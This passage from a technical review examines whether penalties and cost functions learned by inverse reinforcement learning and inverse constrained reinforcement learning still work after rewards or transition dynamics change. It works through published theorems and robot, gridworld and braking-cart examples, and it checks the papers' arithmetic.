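As before, the penalty on slipping is too low on the drier floor and too high on the wetter one. The penalty on crossing errs in the opposite direction, because it reproduces the expert's old policy on every floor. The source data support both corrections equally well, so a designer cannot even tell from them which kind of error to expect.

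Using the learned term as a constraint and solving for a new multiplier does not remove the problem. The expert's average learned cost is about 1.08 per trip under either correction, which becomes the budget. If the learned cost is 10.8 per slip, that budget allows the right share of shortcuts on all three floors. If it is 5.4 per crossing, the budget allows shortcuts on 20% of trips on every floor, however slippery. The new multiplier then enforces a limit on crossings, although the actual rule limits slips.

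Hugessen and colleagues recommend keeping the learned cost positive so that it can only discourage the agent, which makes it easier to interpret and transfer. This narrows the ambiguity. In the example, the potential of the slipped state must lie between −10.8 and 0, because a lower value would reward slipping and a higher one would reward crossing. But each value in that range splits the penalty differently between slipping and crossing. On the floor with a slip probability of 0.2, the share of shortcuts under these corrections ranges from 20% to 86%.

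The formula for the correction also assumes the learner has the right temperature. If that temperature is 10% too high, IRL returns a reward that is 10% too large, apart from shaping. Subtracting the known reward then leaves a tenth of the known reward in the correction. In the shortcut example, the learner would find a bonus of 1 point for the shortcut and 0.6 for the detour, and a penalty of 11.8 per slip. With only one state and two actions, this error is undetectable because the leftover reward and the cost both apply to the same action.

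### Feasible corrections and feasible costs

Entropy keeps the set of possible corrections fairly small because the probability of every action gives information about its value. Without a regulariser, an action that the expert never takes could be slightly or far worse than the expert's choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe this freedom for any convex regulariser in their Theorem 4.5. Under Slater's condition, a reward explains the expert if it equals a slope of the regulariser at the expert's occupancy measure, plus a shaping term, plus any nonnegative multiples of the costs whose limits bind, minus any nonnegative amounts on state-action pairs that the expert never visits. Entropy removes the last term because the expert then tries every action. The term can remain under a squared penalty on visit frequencies. For example, in a variant of their two-action example without the cap,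 the expert always takes the second action, and the reward of the first could be lower by any amount.

In a problem with 36 states and 4 actions, a correction consists of 144 numbers. With entropy regularisation, knowing the expert's policy exactly still leaves 36 degrees of freedom, one potential per state. If the expert is deterministic and there is no regulariser, the possible corrections form a 144-dimensional region bounded by inequalities.

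Yue and colleagues work without a regulariser when they compare reward correction with ICRL. Their Lemma 4.1 gives the condition for a feasible correction: once the learner adds it to the reward, all the expert's actions in a state must be equally good and no other action may be better. Lemma B.14 turns this into a formula. It contains two shaping terms, which combine into one:

$$r(s,a)+\Delta r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')-\zeta(s,a).$$

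Here $V$ is any function of the state, and $\zeta$ is zero for actions the expert takes and at least zero for the others. This is the same set that Theorem 4.5 gives when there is no regulariser and the learner ignores the constraints. It always includes $\Delta r=-r$, which is again the useless solution $c=r$.

For ICRL, the conditions in Lemma 4.3 concern expected future cost. Any action the expert takes must have the same expected cost as the expert's policy from that state. An action that the expert avoids must cost more if it would have earned more reward, and no more if it would not. In the explicit form of Lemma B.19,

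$$c(s,a)=A^r(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s'),$$

where $A^r$ is the extra reward that an action would bring compared with the expert's behaviour. (The lemma only requires $\zeta$ to be at least zero, but Lemma 4.3 requires it to be positive wherever the extra reward is positive.)

The two sets differ in the penalty sizes they allow. If the expert always takes the detour at a slip probability of 0.5, a feasible correction on slipping alone must be at least 8, the exactness threshold, while a feasible cost can be any positive number. This is an advantage for ICRL when the reward or the dynamics change, because the learner has not yet fixed the size of the penalty.

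But both formulas end with the same kind of shaping term, built from the source dynamics. So when Yue and colleagues analyse how well costs transfer, they treat two costs as equivalent if they differ only by such a term. The ambiguity about where the penalty belongs is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer explicit constraint inference to reward correction.

An earlier paper, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024), qualifies this for hard constraints. It keeps only the feasible costs that mark the fewest state-action pairs as more costly than the expert's behaviour, and it sets the shaping term to zero if the constraint is hard. If the constraint is soft, $V$ must equal the expert's expected future cost, so the term remains.

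Setting the term to zero answers the question by convention, and that answer can be wrong. Suppose the true rule bans slipping and the expert always takes the detour. Crossing is the only action that would earn more, so it gets the cost. The slipped state gets none, because the analysis leaves out states where every action breaks the constraint. In the source environment, a ban on crossing has the same effect as a ban on slipping. But if the floor becomes so dry that nobody slips, the ban on crossing still forces the robot to take the detour and give up 4 points per trip.

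### What it takes to recover the right function

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how closely a learned reward must match the expert's to be safely reused in new environments. They say IRL generalises if all the rewards it could return lead to the same optimal occupancy measure in each new environment. Their Theorem 4.12 assumes Slater's condition and a strictly convex regulariser that, like entropy, becomes infinitely steep as an action's probability approaches zero. Under these assumptions, IRL generalises to all transition laws in a neighbourhood of the source law, however small, and to all constraint thresholds if and only if every reward it could return equals the expert's plus a constant.

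Adding a constant to the expert's reward never changes the best policy, which proves one direction. For the other, the proof loosens the thresholds until no constraint binds. A recovered reward then works under a new law only if it differs from the expert's reward by a shaping term for that law. The proof next constructs two laws whose only shared shaping terms are constants. Under the first, one action leaves the agent in place and another moves it one step along a line of states. Under the second, the two actions swap roles. Mixing a little of each into the source law gives two laws very close to it, and for almost any mixing proportion these also share only constant shaping terms. A reward that works under both can therefore differ from the expert's only by a constant.

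The theorem requires identical behaviour, so even a tiny difference counts as a failure. In the shortcut example, lowering the slip probability from 0.5 to 0.49 raises the share of shortcuts from 20% to 21.8% if the penalty is on slipping, and leaves it at 20% if the penalty is on crossing. The theorem guarantees that two such corrections produce different behaviour under some nearby law, but a designer still has to work out whether the difference matters.

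One way to remove the ambiguity is to use demonstrations from several environments, as Cao and colleagues showed and as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do with fewer demonstrations by choosing the environments actively. With a single environment, the learner has to restrict the functions it considers. Proposition 4.14 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives a sufficient condition. Suppose every reward in the class is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are these features, $U$ the matrix of shaping terms under the source dynamics, with one column per state, and $C$ the matrix of known costs. If

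$$\operatorname{rank}[X,U,C]=\operatorname{rank}X+\operatorname{rank}[U,C],$$

then constrained IRL recovers the expert's reward exactly. The condition means that no reward in the class, other than zero, is a combination of shaping terms and costs. In Example 4.4 it cannot hold for any useful class, because the shaping term and the cost together already produce every possible reward on two actions.

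The same argument works for ICRL with the roles exchanged. Under entropy, the learner knows $\lambda^*c$ up to a shaping term, so it recovers $\lambda^*c$ exactly if no nonzero cost in its class is a shaping term. In the shortcut example, this condition holds if slipping is the only feature in the class, but fails if slipping and crossing are separate features, because shaping can move the penalty from one to the other. So the learned penalty is the constraint times a number only if the designer already knew that the rule concerned slipping.

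Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, restrict the task reward, which they do not assume is known, instead of the cost. Their method learns an overall reward by IRL, searches a hand-picked class for the task reward whose policy is closest to the overall policy, and treats the remainder as the constraint. For a new task, it solves for a new multiplier, using the largest learned cost on any demonstrated step as the cost limit.

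In one of their tasks, a robot carries an object on a tray and must not let it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The task features describe only the positions of the tray and the goal, so anything the learner finds out about tilting has to go into the remainder. Across simulated tasks, including carrying new objects, the method's success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best method's. This is good evidence that a remainder can serve as a constraint when the features suit the task, but it does not establish that the remainder is proportional to the true cost. This is because a shaping term that the task features cannot express would also end up in the remainder, and a robot can keep a tray level with a cost function that is only roughly right.

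### Ignoring the constraints

A learner might also run ordinary IRL without specifying the constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give two caveats. The reward class must be rich enough to include the penalty. Also, if a constraint binds, the set of rewards that IRL returns may not include the expert's true reward, so the learned reward may fail once the constraint is lifted.

The first caveat conflicts with the rank condition. A class that meets the condition contains no combination of shaping terms and costs, so adding a penalty to the expert's reward gives a reward outside the class. Therefore, if the class lets constrained IRL identify the reward, unconstrained IRL cannot reproduce the expert whenever the constraint affects the expert's behaviour.

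A gridworld experiment in the same paper shows both problems. The agent moves among 36 cells, two of which give a reward, and may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted rectangles. The experiment uses two classes of rewards, one with a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells, which meets the rank condition, and one with a feature for every cell, which does not. The learners receive the expert's exact occupancy measure, so there is no sampling error. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the expert's and the learned occupancy measures, which can be at most 2.

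Under the original limits, constrained IRL had an error below 0.00001 with either set of features. Unconstrained IRL had an error of 0.095 with the boundary features, which cannot express the penalty, and 0.009 with the full set, which can. After the experimenters lifted the limits, constrained IRL still had almost no error with the boundary features and an error of 0.02 with the full set. The errors of unconstrained IRL rose to 0.24 and 0.28, because its rewards still contained penalties for constraints that no longer applied. The transition law stayed the same, so the increases come from the new limits alone.

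The second caveat is less serious in ICRL because the true reward is known, so a designer who lifts the constraint can discard the correction and go back to that reward. This doesn't work if the designer only changes the limit, because each limit needs its own penalty.

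## Tests of carrying a learned penalty to a new environment

Most of the direct evidence on how a learned penalty performs in a new environment comes from Yue and colleagues. They compare two agents. The first adds the correction learned in the source to the target's reward. The second keeps the learned cost function and solves a constrained problem in the target. They argue that a change in reward or dynamics can offset the correction, so that the first agent breaks a constraint that the second obeys. They show that this can happen, but their results provide little evidence about changed dynamics alone, because the reward nearly always changes too.

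### Two paths

Their opening example closely resembles the path example in the survey by Liu and colleagues, which shares three authors with their paper. In the general form of the survey's example, the penalty is $1+\eta$ for any positive $\eta$, and the second path's reward falls from 9 to $9-2\eta$. The shortest path's advantage then grows from 1 to $1+2\eta$, which exceeds the penalty.

Yue and colleagues start with a penalty of $1+\beta$, a forbidden path that earns 2, and an allowed path that earns 1. In their target environment, the forbidden path earns $2+\beta$ and the allowed path earns $1-\beta$. The forbidden path's advantage therefore grows from 1 to $1+2\beta$, which gives the same inequality with different numbers.

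Their drawing of the target has two labels, one for higher rewards and one for downward winds, but the calculation includes only the two path totals. Wind could lower the total of the safe path, much as the closed door lowered the value of the detour earlier. It could also change how often an agent on the forbidden path reaches the penalised state, which would change the average penalty. The example keeps the penalty at its full size, so it illustrates only a change in reward.

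In both examples the new rewards also depend on the size of the penalty. This proves that every fixed penalty fails in some environment, but not that a particular penalty fails in a particular target environment. With rewards of 10 and 9, a learner that had chosen a penalty of 5 would stay off the shortest path until the second path's reward fell to 5.

### How a target can offset the correction

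Theorem 5.3 of Yue and colleagues gives the general condition for a hard constraint. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of the corrected reward $r+\Delta r$ in the source, for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the expert. Let $Q'(s,a)$ be the same quantity in the target, with the reward $r'$, the dynamics $P'$, the target expert's policy and the old correction $\Delta r$. The change in value is $D=Q'-Q$. Let $a_E$ be the source expert's action and $a_C$ an action that breaks the constraint in both environments.

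The correction works in the source but makes the forbidden action look better in the target if

$$0\;\le\; Q(s,a_E)-Q(s,a_C)\;<\;D(s,a_C)-D(s,a_E).$$

The middle expression is the safety margin in the source. The right-hand side is how much more the forbidden action gains from the move than the expert's action does. (The theorem adds matching conditions for the remaining actions, so that the expert's action is best in the source and the forbidden one is best in the target.)

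So far this only restates that $Q'(s,a_C)$ is greater than $Q'(s,a_E)$. The useful part is a formula for $D$. Let $T=P\pi_E$ be the matrix that takes each state and action to the next state and the expert's action there, and let $T'=P'\pi'_E$ be its counterpart in the target. The values then satisfy

$$r+\Delta r=(I-\gamma T)\,Q,\qquad r'+\Delta r=(I-\gamma T')\,Q'.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the correction, and rearranging gives

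$$D=(I-\gamma T')^{-1}\Big[\underbrace{r'-r}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\gamma(P'-P)\,\pi'_E\,Q}_{\text{transitions}}+\underbrace{\gamma P\,(\pi'_E-\pi_E)\,Q}_{\text{policy}}\Big].$$

This is equation 34 in the paper. The first term is the change in immediate reward. The second is the change in where actions lead, with each destination valued as in the source. The third is the change in what the expert does afterwards. The inverse matrix in front adds up these changes over the rest of the run.

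The correction is now implicit in $Q$. If the new dynamics lead into a penalised state less often, the transition term accounts for the penalties that the agent now avoids. The same effect makes a fixed weight too small on a drier floor.

The theorem covers every target that meets its conditions, but it doesn't establish how common such targets are. Its values also assume that the agent follows the target expert after the first action. The inequality therefore proves that the expert's policy is not optimal under the corrected reward. It does not prove that an agent free to plan all its actions will reach that state or take the forbidden action there.

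### The two-column grid

An appendix illustrates the theorem with a grid of two columns and five rows. A robot starts at the bottom of the left column and earns a reward of 10 for reaching its top. The middle cell of that column is forbidden. Moves always succeed in the source environment, and the discount factor is 0.7.

The choice that matters comes one cell below the forbidden one, at what can be called the fork. Going straight up takes three moves to the goal, and going around through the right column takes five. The goal reward arrives on the last move, so the discounted values are

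$$0.7^2\times 10=4.9\quad\text{and}\quad 0.7^4\times 10=2.401.$$

Without a constraint, the robot would go straight up. Any penalty above 2.499 for entering the forbidden cell makes it go around. Yue and colleagues choose a penalty of 3, which lowers the value of the direct route to 1.9, 0.501 below the value of the detour.

Their target environment doubles the goal reward to 20 and adds a "stochasticity" of 0.3 in four cells: the fork, the cell to its right and the top two cells of the right column. They report that the direct route is now worth 6.8 and the way around 4.046, so the robot enters the forbidden cell.

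Doubling the reward is enough to make the robot prefer the forbidden cell. If every move still succeeds, the direct route is then worth $-3+0.7^2\times 20=6.8$ and the way around is worth $0.7^4\times 20=4.802$. More generally, if the reward grows by a factor $k$, the robot prefers the forbidden cell once $k$ exceeds about 1.2, because $4.9k-3$ is then greater than $2.401k$.

Doubling all the rewards while keeping the penalty at 3 leads to the same choices as keeping the original rewards and halving the penalty to 1.5. The penalty fails because the source environment required about 2.5. A penalty of 6 would have explained the expert's behavior just as well and would still have worked after the doubling, since the direct route would then be worth 3.8 against 4.802. The example depends on the learner having picked a penalty only slightly above the minimum.

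The appendix's numerical check of the theorem states that the forbidden action gains 3.701 more than the expert's action, but the action values printed above it imply a difference of only 3.255. Both numbers are far above the margin of 0.501, so the robot's choice is the same either way.

### Slip without a larger reward

The grid would be better evidence about dynamics if the slips alone reversed the choice. Halving 4.046 gives 2.02 for the way around, against 1.9 for the direct route, which suggests that they don't. But the penalty of 3 does not shrink with the reward, so the case needs a separate calculation and a rule for what happens in a slip, which Yue and colleagues do not define for this grid.

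One natural rule is the kind used in the paper's larger mazes, where the robot sometimes moves in a random direction. Suppose that 30% of moves from a slippery cell are in a random direction, with all four directions equally likely, and that a robot that hits a wall stays where it is. With a reward of 20, the way around then has a value of 4.06, close to the paper's 4.046. With the original reward of 10, its value is 1.97, which is still more than 1.9, so the robot goes around.

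The table compares the two routes from the fork under several changes. Like the paper's arithmetic, it treats the first move from the fork as certain.

| Change from the source | Through the forbidden cell | Around it | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 2.40 | Around |
| Reward doubled | 6.8 | 4.80 | Through |
| Random slips, 30% | 1.9 | 1.97 | Around |
| Random slips, 35% | 1.9 | 1.89 | Through |
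| Pushed down one cell instead of moving, 30% | 1.9 | 1.62 | Through |
| Reward doubled and slips, as reported | 6.8 | 4.05 | Through |

Changed dynamics can reverse the choice even when the reward stays the same. At a 30% slip rate, whether this happens depends on the direction of the slips. Random slips lower the value of the way around by 0.43, slightly less than the margin of 0.501, so the choice doesn't change. Downward pushes lower it by 0.78, which is enough to reverse the choice.

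Slips into the forbidden cell do not change the result for random slips. The fork is the only cell next to it that could be slippery. If the fork is slippery, as the paper's list of cells implies, a random slip there is equally likely whichever way the robot tries to go. The values become about 1.83 for going around and 1.79 for going straight up, which are closer together but in the same order.

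Slips do affect what a ban would require. Even a robot that heads for the right column at once can slip back to the fork and from there into the forbidden cell, which happens on about 0.8% of trips. Every route to the goal carries some risk of this, so a zero budget, taken literally, would keep the robot in the bottom row, where it earns nothing.

When the wind pushes downward, the theorem's condition can hold without any violation. If the wind also blows at the fork, going up from the starting corner is worth about 1.10 and going right is worth about 1.13. The robot therefore goes right, and since the wind can only push it down within the right column, it never reaches the fork, where it would choose the forbidden cell. If moves from the fork are certain, going up from the corner is worth 1.33, and the robot does enter the forbidden cell.

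The three-way split in equation 34 also needs care, because its reward term values the extra reward under the target's dynamics and so includes some of the effect of the slips. With random slips and a doubled reward, 2.93 of the shift falls under reward and 0.43 under transitions. Changing the reward first and the dynamics second would instead give 2.50 and 0.86. In both cases the reward contributes most of the shift, and its part alone is at least five times the margin.

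### Four mazes

The main experiments use four gridworlds of 7 × 7 cells. In each, the robot starts in a corner, can move in eight directions and has 50 steps to reach a goal. Entering a forbidden cell incurs a cost of 1, and the robot receives a reward only at the goal. The discount factor is again 0.7. Yue and colleagues trained the experts under the true constraint and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

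In the source mazes, 5% of moves are in a random direction and the goal is worth 1. In the four targets, 10% of moves are random and the goal is worth 2, 7, 7 and 15. The corrections led to costs above zero in the targets, whereas with the transferred cost functions, costs converged to zero and rewards approached the expert's.

The change in reward is much larger than the change in dynamics. A random move is sometimes the intended one, so the chance that a move goes as intended falls only from about 96% to 91%. Multiplying the goal reward by 15 while keeping the penalty fixed leads to the same choices as dividing the penalty by 15. The four tests are therefore equivalent to carrying over a half, a seventh, a seventh and a fifteenth of the learned penalty into slightly more slippery mazes. With the penalty reduced this much, an agent might well have broken the constraint even without the extra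 slips.

A second experiment supports this reading for the first maze. Yue and colleagues gave the constraint a small positive budget, 0.015, and changed only the goal reward. The fixed correction kept the robot within the budget at rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4, but not at 1.6, 1.8 or 2. The transferred cost function was safe at all six rewards. In the main experiment, the first maze's target environment had a goal reward of 2, which is enough to make the correction fail in the version with a budget.

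The robot stayed safe when the reward was raised by a factor of 1.4, which is equivalent to dividing the penalty by 1.4, but not when the factor was 1.6. The learned penalty was therefore between 1.4 and 1.6 times the smallest one that would have worked in the source. A change in slip alone would have to raise the required penalty by at least 40% to cause the same failure. In the two-column grid, going from no slips to 30% random slips raises it by only 17%, from 2.50 to 2.93. The mazes have a different layout, but a rise in the slip rate from 5% to 10% may have been too small to cause it.

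The theory for soft constraints also gives changes in reward a larger role than changes in dynamics. On a poster about the paper, Yue and colleagues list changed rewards and changed transitions as influences on a transferred correction, but only changed transitions as an influence on a transferred cost function. So the advantage they claim for the cost function is that it resists changes in reward. In the paper's one soft-constraint example where only the dynamics change, the transferred cost function fails.

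### A simulated robot

The last experiment uses the simulated half-cheetah, which must keep its horizontal position above −3. Yue and colleagues learned a correction and a cost function from a fixed set of expert runs, then tested both in a target environment. In that environment, they multiplied all rewards by 1.1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every observation.

In the source environment, the agent with the correction learned to avoid violations sooner than the agent with the cost function. In the target environment, the correction failed to prevent violations, and the cost function transferred better. Each result comes from three seeds, a small number for this task. Hugessen and colleagues used five on the same kind of robot and still saw wide variation.

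Neither change affects the dynamics in the sense used here. The noise changes what the robot perceives, but not the probability of each next state given the true state and the action. A robot near the limit may misjudge its position and cross it by mistake. This is a danger for a deployed robot, but it is a different problem from a penalty becoming too small because an action now leads elsewhere.

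Yue and colleagues' use of IRL-Base instead of the better-performing IRL-Plus adds to the uncertainty. If IRL-Base's reward rescaling stayed on in the target environment, it would have cancelled most of the 10% increase in reward, leaving the noise as the main change. The experiment also builds on two existing codebases whose methods train policies with different algorithms, SAC and PPO. If each method kept its original algorithm, that could account for part of the difference in transfer.

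| Test | Change in reward | Change in dynamics | Result with the fixed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-column grid | Doubled | 30% slips in four cells | Enters the forbidden cell |
| Four mazes | Multiplied by 2, 7, 7 and 15 | Random moves from 5% to 10% | Costs above zero |
| First maze with a budget | Multiplied by up to 2 | None | Unsafe from 1.6 upwards |
| Half-cheetah | Multiplied by 1.1 | None, but noisy observations | Violations |

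### Separating what was learned from how it is used

All the comparisons between the two agents have a further problem, because the agents differ both in what they learned and in whether they may adjust its weight. The agent with the correction adds it to the new reward at its old size, while the agent with the cost function solves a constrained problem in the target environment and so can find a new multiplier.

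The tests therefore leave out the procedure that Hugessen and colleagues recommend, which reuses the learned function as a constraint with a new multiplier. In the two-column grid with the doubled reward, this procedure works even though the learned correction of −3 fails as a fixed penalty. The correction becomes a cost of 3 with a budget of zero. The robot goes around only if the total penalty exceeds about 5, so any multiplier above 1.67 is enough, and an algorithm that raises the multiplier after each violation would find one.

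The results do support Yue and colleagues on the method they define, in which the agent maximises the corrected reward directly. They don't show that learning with IRL loses information about the constraint that ICRL would have kept. Two extra agents would help to separate these claims. One would use the IRL correction as a constraint and solve for a new multiplier. The other would multiply the ICRL cost function by its source multiplier and subtract it from the reward as a fixed penalty. If the weight is the problem, the first should be safe and the second should fail. If the first also fails, the learned function itself may be at fault. (An ICRL constraint is not immune to this, since it can depend on the source dynamics too, as Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove.)

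No direct reply to or replication of these transfer tests seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest related experiment is in *ILCL* (2025), which compares several constraint learners with two IRL methods in new, randomly generated environments. It uses the learned constraint to train a new policy in each environment. The IRL methods learn their own reward instead of a correction to a known one, and *ILCL* gives them extra features to help. The experiment is a useful test of whole methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a fixed penalty or a change in transition probabilities.

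Work on transferable rewards deliberately varies the dynamics. Villin and colleagues obtain guarantees for transfer to any dynamics, with a rate that does not depend on how many source dynamics are available. Such methods look for one reward that experts share across environments, but experts who share a budget may not have one. In the shortcut example with entropy, the experts at slip probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 behave as if a crossing carried an average penalty of 4, 5.4 and 5.9 points, respectively. A fixed penalty for crossing plus a fixed penalty for slipping would produce an average that rises by equal amounts between these evenly spaced probabilities, so it could match any two of the experts but not all three.

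A clean test of changed dynamics would hold the goal reward at 1 and vary only the transition probabilities. It would also report how far the learned penalty exceeds the minimum needed in the source, since a large margin can hide the effect of the change. Making moves more random, as in the mazes, is a weak test because an agent that steps towards a forbidden cell enters it on more than nine moves in ten in both the source and the target, so the average penalty for trying hardly changes. A stronger test would lower the probability that taking the shortcut leads to the forbidden outcome, as on the drier floor.

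## When the inferred constraint itself does not transfer

In tests by Yue and colleagues, agents with a transferred cost function stayed safe where agents with a fixed correction did not. This advantage holds only if the learned cost still identifies the right behaviour in the target environment, which a change in dynamics can also prevent.

### What a transferred ban guarantees

Lemma 5.2 of Yue and colleagues gives the guarantee for hard constraints. It concerns the set $G$ of state-action pairs whose action would earn more than the expert's behaviour in the source and more than the target expert's behaviour in the target. Since an optimal expert would pass up such an action only to obey a constraint, every pair in $G$ breaks the constraint in both environments. According to the lemma, a feasible learned cost keeps the agent from taking any action in $G$ in the target. This is because the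 learned cost of each pair is positive and a hard constraint allows no cost, so any policy that gives the action a positive probability breaks the constraint.

Neither the reward nor the transition probabilities appear in that argument. In the shortcut example with a ban on slipping, a learned ban on crossing keeps the robot off the strip whether it slips on half its crossings or on one in a thousand. A fixed penalty below 4,000 fails at some slip rate in that range.

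The lemma's similarity assumption requires only that $G$ contain at least one pair, so most of the target may lie outside the guarantee. Suppose the warehouse has a second wet strip behind a door that is shut on half of all trips. In the source, that route earns 5 points on average, less than the detour's 6, so the expert would avoid it even without a rule. Under Yue and colleagues' conditions, a feasible cost therefore cannot mark the second strip. In the target, the door is always open and the route earns 10. The robot takes it and slips, although the first strip still belongs to $G$ and the ban on it still works.

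The proof also assumes that the learned cost is placed on the forbidden action itself, but a feasible cost only has to give that action a higher expected future cost. Suppose the true rule bans falling, and every robot that falls in the source skids first. A cost on skidding then explains the expert's behavior as well as a cost on falling does. If the strip in the target has a raised edge that trips robots without making them skid, a cost on skidding permits the crossing, even though crossing is in $G$. Placing the cost on the crossing prevents this, but as the discussion of shaping showed, it also forces needless detours once the floor is dry.

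### Bans when moves go astray

A robot can always obey a ban on choosing an action, but it may not be able to obey a ban on entering a state. In the target mazes, a tenth of moves go in one of eight random directions, so a robot beside a forbidden cell has a 0.1/8, or 1.25%, chance of entering it at each step, even if it always aims elsewhere. Over three steps beside the cell, the risk is about 3.7%, compared with 1.9% at the source's slip rate of 5%.

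If every route to the goal carries such a risk, as in the two-column grid, a literal budget of zero rules them all out, and the designer has to decide what the ban means. It could cover only intended moves, so that the robot must never steer into the cell but may pass next to it any number of times. It could instead become a small budget for accidental entries. A budget of 2% permits the three-step passage in the source but not in the target, so the budget, like a penalty weight, may need to change when the floor changes.

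Anwar and colleagues note that their method's probability formula holds only for deterministic dynamics. Under those dynamics, a ban on aiming at a forbidden state is also a ban on entering it, because an agent that never aims at such a state never enters one. Costs still converged to zero in the slippery mazes of Yue and colleagues, so either the learned routes stayed away from forbidden cells or the remaining risk was too small to notice in a discounted average.

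### A soft cost on the wrong scale

With a positive budget, the size of the learned cost matters too. Yue and colleagues give an example in which a change in dynamics alone makes a transferred cost fail. In their two-column grid, entering the forbidden cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, ignoring a discount factor that multiplies every number equally. Going straight up would cost 1, so the expert goes around. Any learned cost above 0.8 would explain this, and the learner infers 0.85.

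In the target, a robot that moves up from the fork enters the forbidden cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends up in the right column. The expected learned cost of going straight up is now 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is within the budget, so the robot goes that way. But the true expected cost is 0.9, which exceeds the budget.

A new multiplier cannot repair this, because the robot already satisfies the constraint it has. For a learned cost $k$ below 1 and a probability $q$ of entering the cell, the robot wrongly takes the path whenever

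$$0.8<q\le\frac{0.8}{k}.$$

With $k=0.85$, that means any probability between 0.8 and about 0.94. A learned cost above 1 causes the opposite error. If $k=2$ and $q=0.5$, the path's learned cost is 1, so the robot avoids it although its true cost is 0.5.

The example depends on an expert who never randomises, which the paper's theory for soft constraints assumes. An expert free to randomise would go straight up on 80% of trips, because that earns more and uses the whole budget. A learned cost of 0.85 could not explain this behaviour, since it would permit the path on 94% of trips, and only a cost of 1 would fit. An expert who uses up the budget therefore reveals the scale of the cost, which the deterministic expert in the example does not.

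Yue and colleagues recover a guarantee for soft constraints, but only if the transition law stays the same and the source's optimal policies remain optimal in the target. The guarantee therefore does not apply when the dynamics change.

### A bound on the loss

A learned cost can also keep the agent safe but make it give up reward. Theorem 5.7 of Yue and colleagues bounds a loss of this kind for agents with an entropy term, assuming that the true cost $c$ is the same in both environments. Let $r'$ be the target's reward, $\lambda'$ its own optimal multiplier and $\hat c$ the learned cost. Take the policy that is best for $r'-\lambda'c$ in the target and score it on $r'-\lambda'\hat c$ instead. If it falls short of the best possible score by at most $\varepsilon$, the learned cost is $\varepsilon$-transferable. The theorem gives

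$$\varepsilon=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\tfrac12\,d^2\sin^2\theta,\;\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma}\Big\}.$$

Here $d$ is the error in the learned cost, ignoring any part that is only shaping under the target's dynamics. The angle $\theta$ measures the difference in direction between the shaping terms of the two transition laws, and is zero if the laws are the same. The shortfall $\varepsilon_1$ uses the target's reward and multiplier but the source's dynamics, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem.

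The theorem uses the target's multiplier, so it assumes that someone has solved for the weight again and does not help a designer who keeps the old one. It also applies the true cost's multiplier to the learned cost, so it treats a learned cost that is eight times too large everywhere as a serious error. In practice, a new multiplier and a budget in matching units would make that error harmless, as they did for the learned cost of 8 per slip.

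The bound should also include the multiplier. The proof compares $r'-\lambda'c$ with $r'-\lambda'\hat c$, which differ by $\lambda'$ times the error in the learned cost, so the term with $d^2$ needs a factor of $\lambda'^2$. In the shortcut example with entropy, the multiplier rises from 10.8 to 20 when the slip probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the same error in the learned cost contributes about 3.4 times as much to the bound.

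The bound is far too loose to use as a safety margin. In a maze with 49 cells, eight moves, a discount factor of 0.7, a temperature of 1 and rewards of size 1, the constants multiply $\varepsilon_1$ by more than $10^{14}$. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every permitted state with some minimum frequency, which an agent heading straight for its goal would not normally do. The theorem is useful for identifying the error in the cost and the distance between the two transition laws as the quantities that matter.

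### States from which failure is inevitable

Qadri and colleagues found a more basic way that a learned constraint can depend on the source's dynamics. They distinguish the failure set, which contains the states where the harm has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which also contains every state from which the harm is inevitable. For example, a car touching a tree is in both, while one a metre away and moving too fast to stop is only in the tube.

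An expert who never fails never enters the tube either. Their Lemma 4.1 therefore shows that banning the whole tube leaves exactly the same optimal policies as banning the failure set, so demonstrations from one system cannot separate the two. Theorem 4.2 shows that an idealised learner picks the tube. The learner starts without a constraint and, because of its entropy term, visits every state. The expert also has an entropy term and visits every state outside the tube, but none inside it. The best classifier for telling the two apart scores each state by

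$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each one visits the state. The score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, which is the tube. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited as well, so Qadri and colleagues combine demonstrations from many tasks to cover more of them.

A cart driving towards a ledge at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $a$ needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop. If the source cart brakes at 2 m/s², the learner marks as forbidden every state in which the cart is less than $v^2/4$ metres from the ledge. A cart that brakes at a different rate needs a different stopping distance, so this constraint does not transfer to it.

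| Target's brakes | Distance needed at 2 m/s | Distance in the learned constraint | Learned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 m | 1 m | Too large |
| 2 m/s² | 1 m | 1 m | Correct |
| 1 m/s² | 2 m | 1 m | Too small |

With better brakes, the learned constraint limits the cart to 2 m/s at one metre from the ledge, although 2.8 m/s would be safe. The constraint can also make the problem unsolvable. A cart that starts 0.8 metres from the ledge at 2 m/s has already broken it, even though the cart could stop with 0.3 metres to spare.

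With worse brakes, a cart 1.5 metres from the ledge at 2 m/s satisfies the learned constraint but will go over it whatever the cart does. Under full braking, the cart violates the learned constraint half a metre from the ledge, at 1.4 m/s, and goes over at 1 m/s. A safety filter that checks only the next step would let the cart reach a state where no permitted action is left. A planner that solves the whole problem with the target's dynamics would predict the violation and slow the cart earlier.

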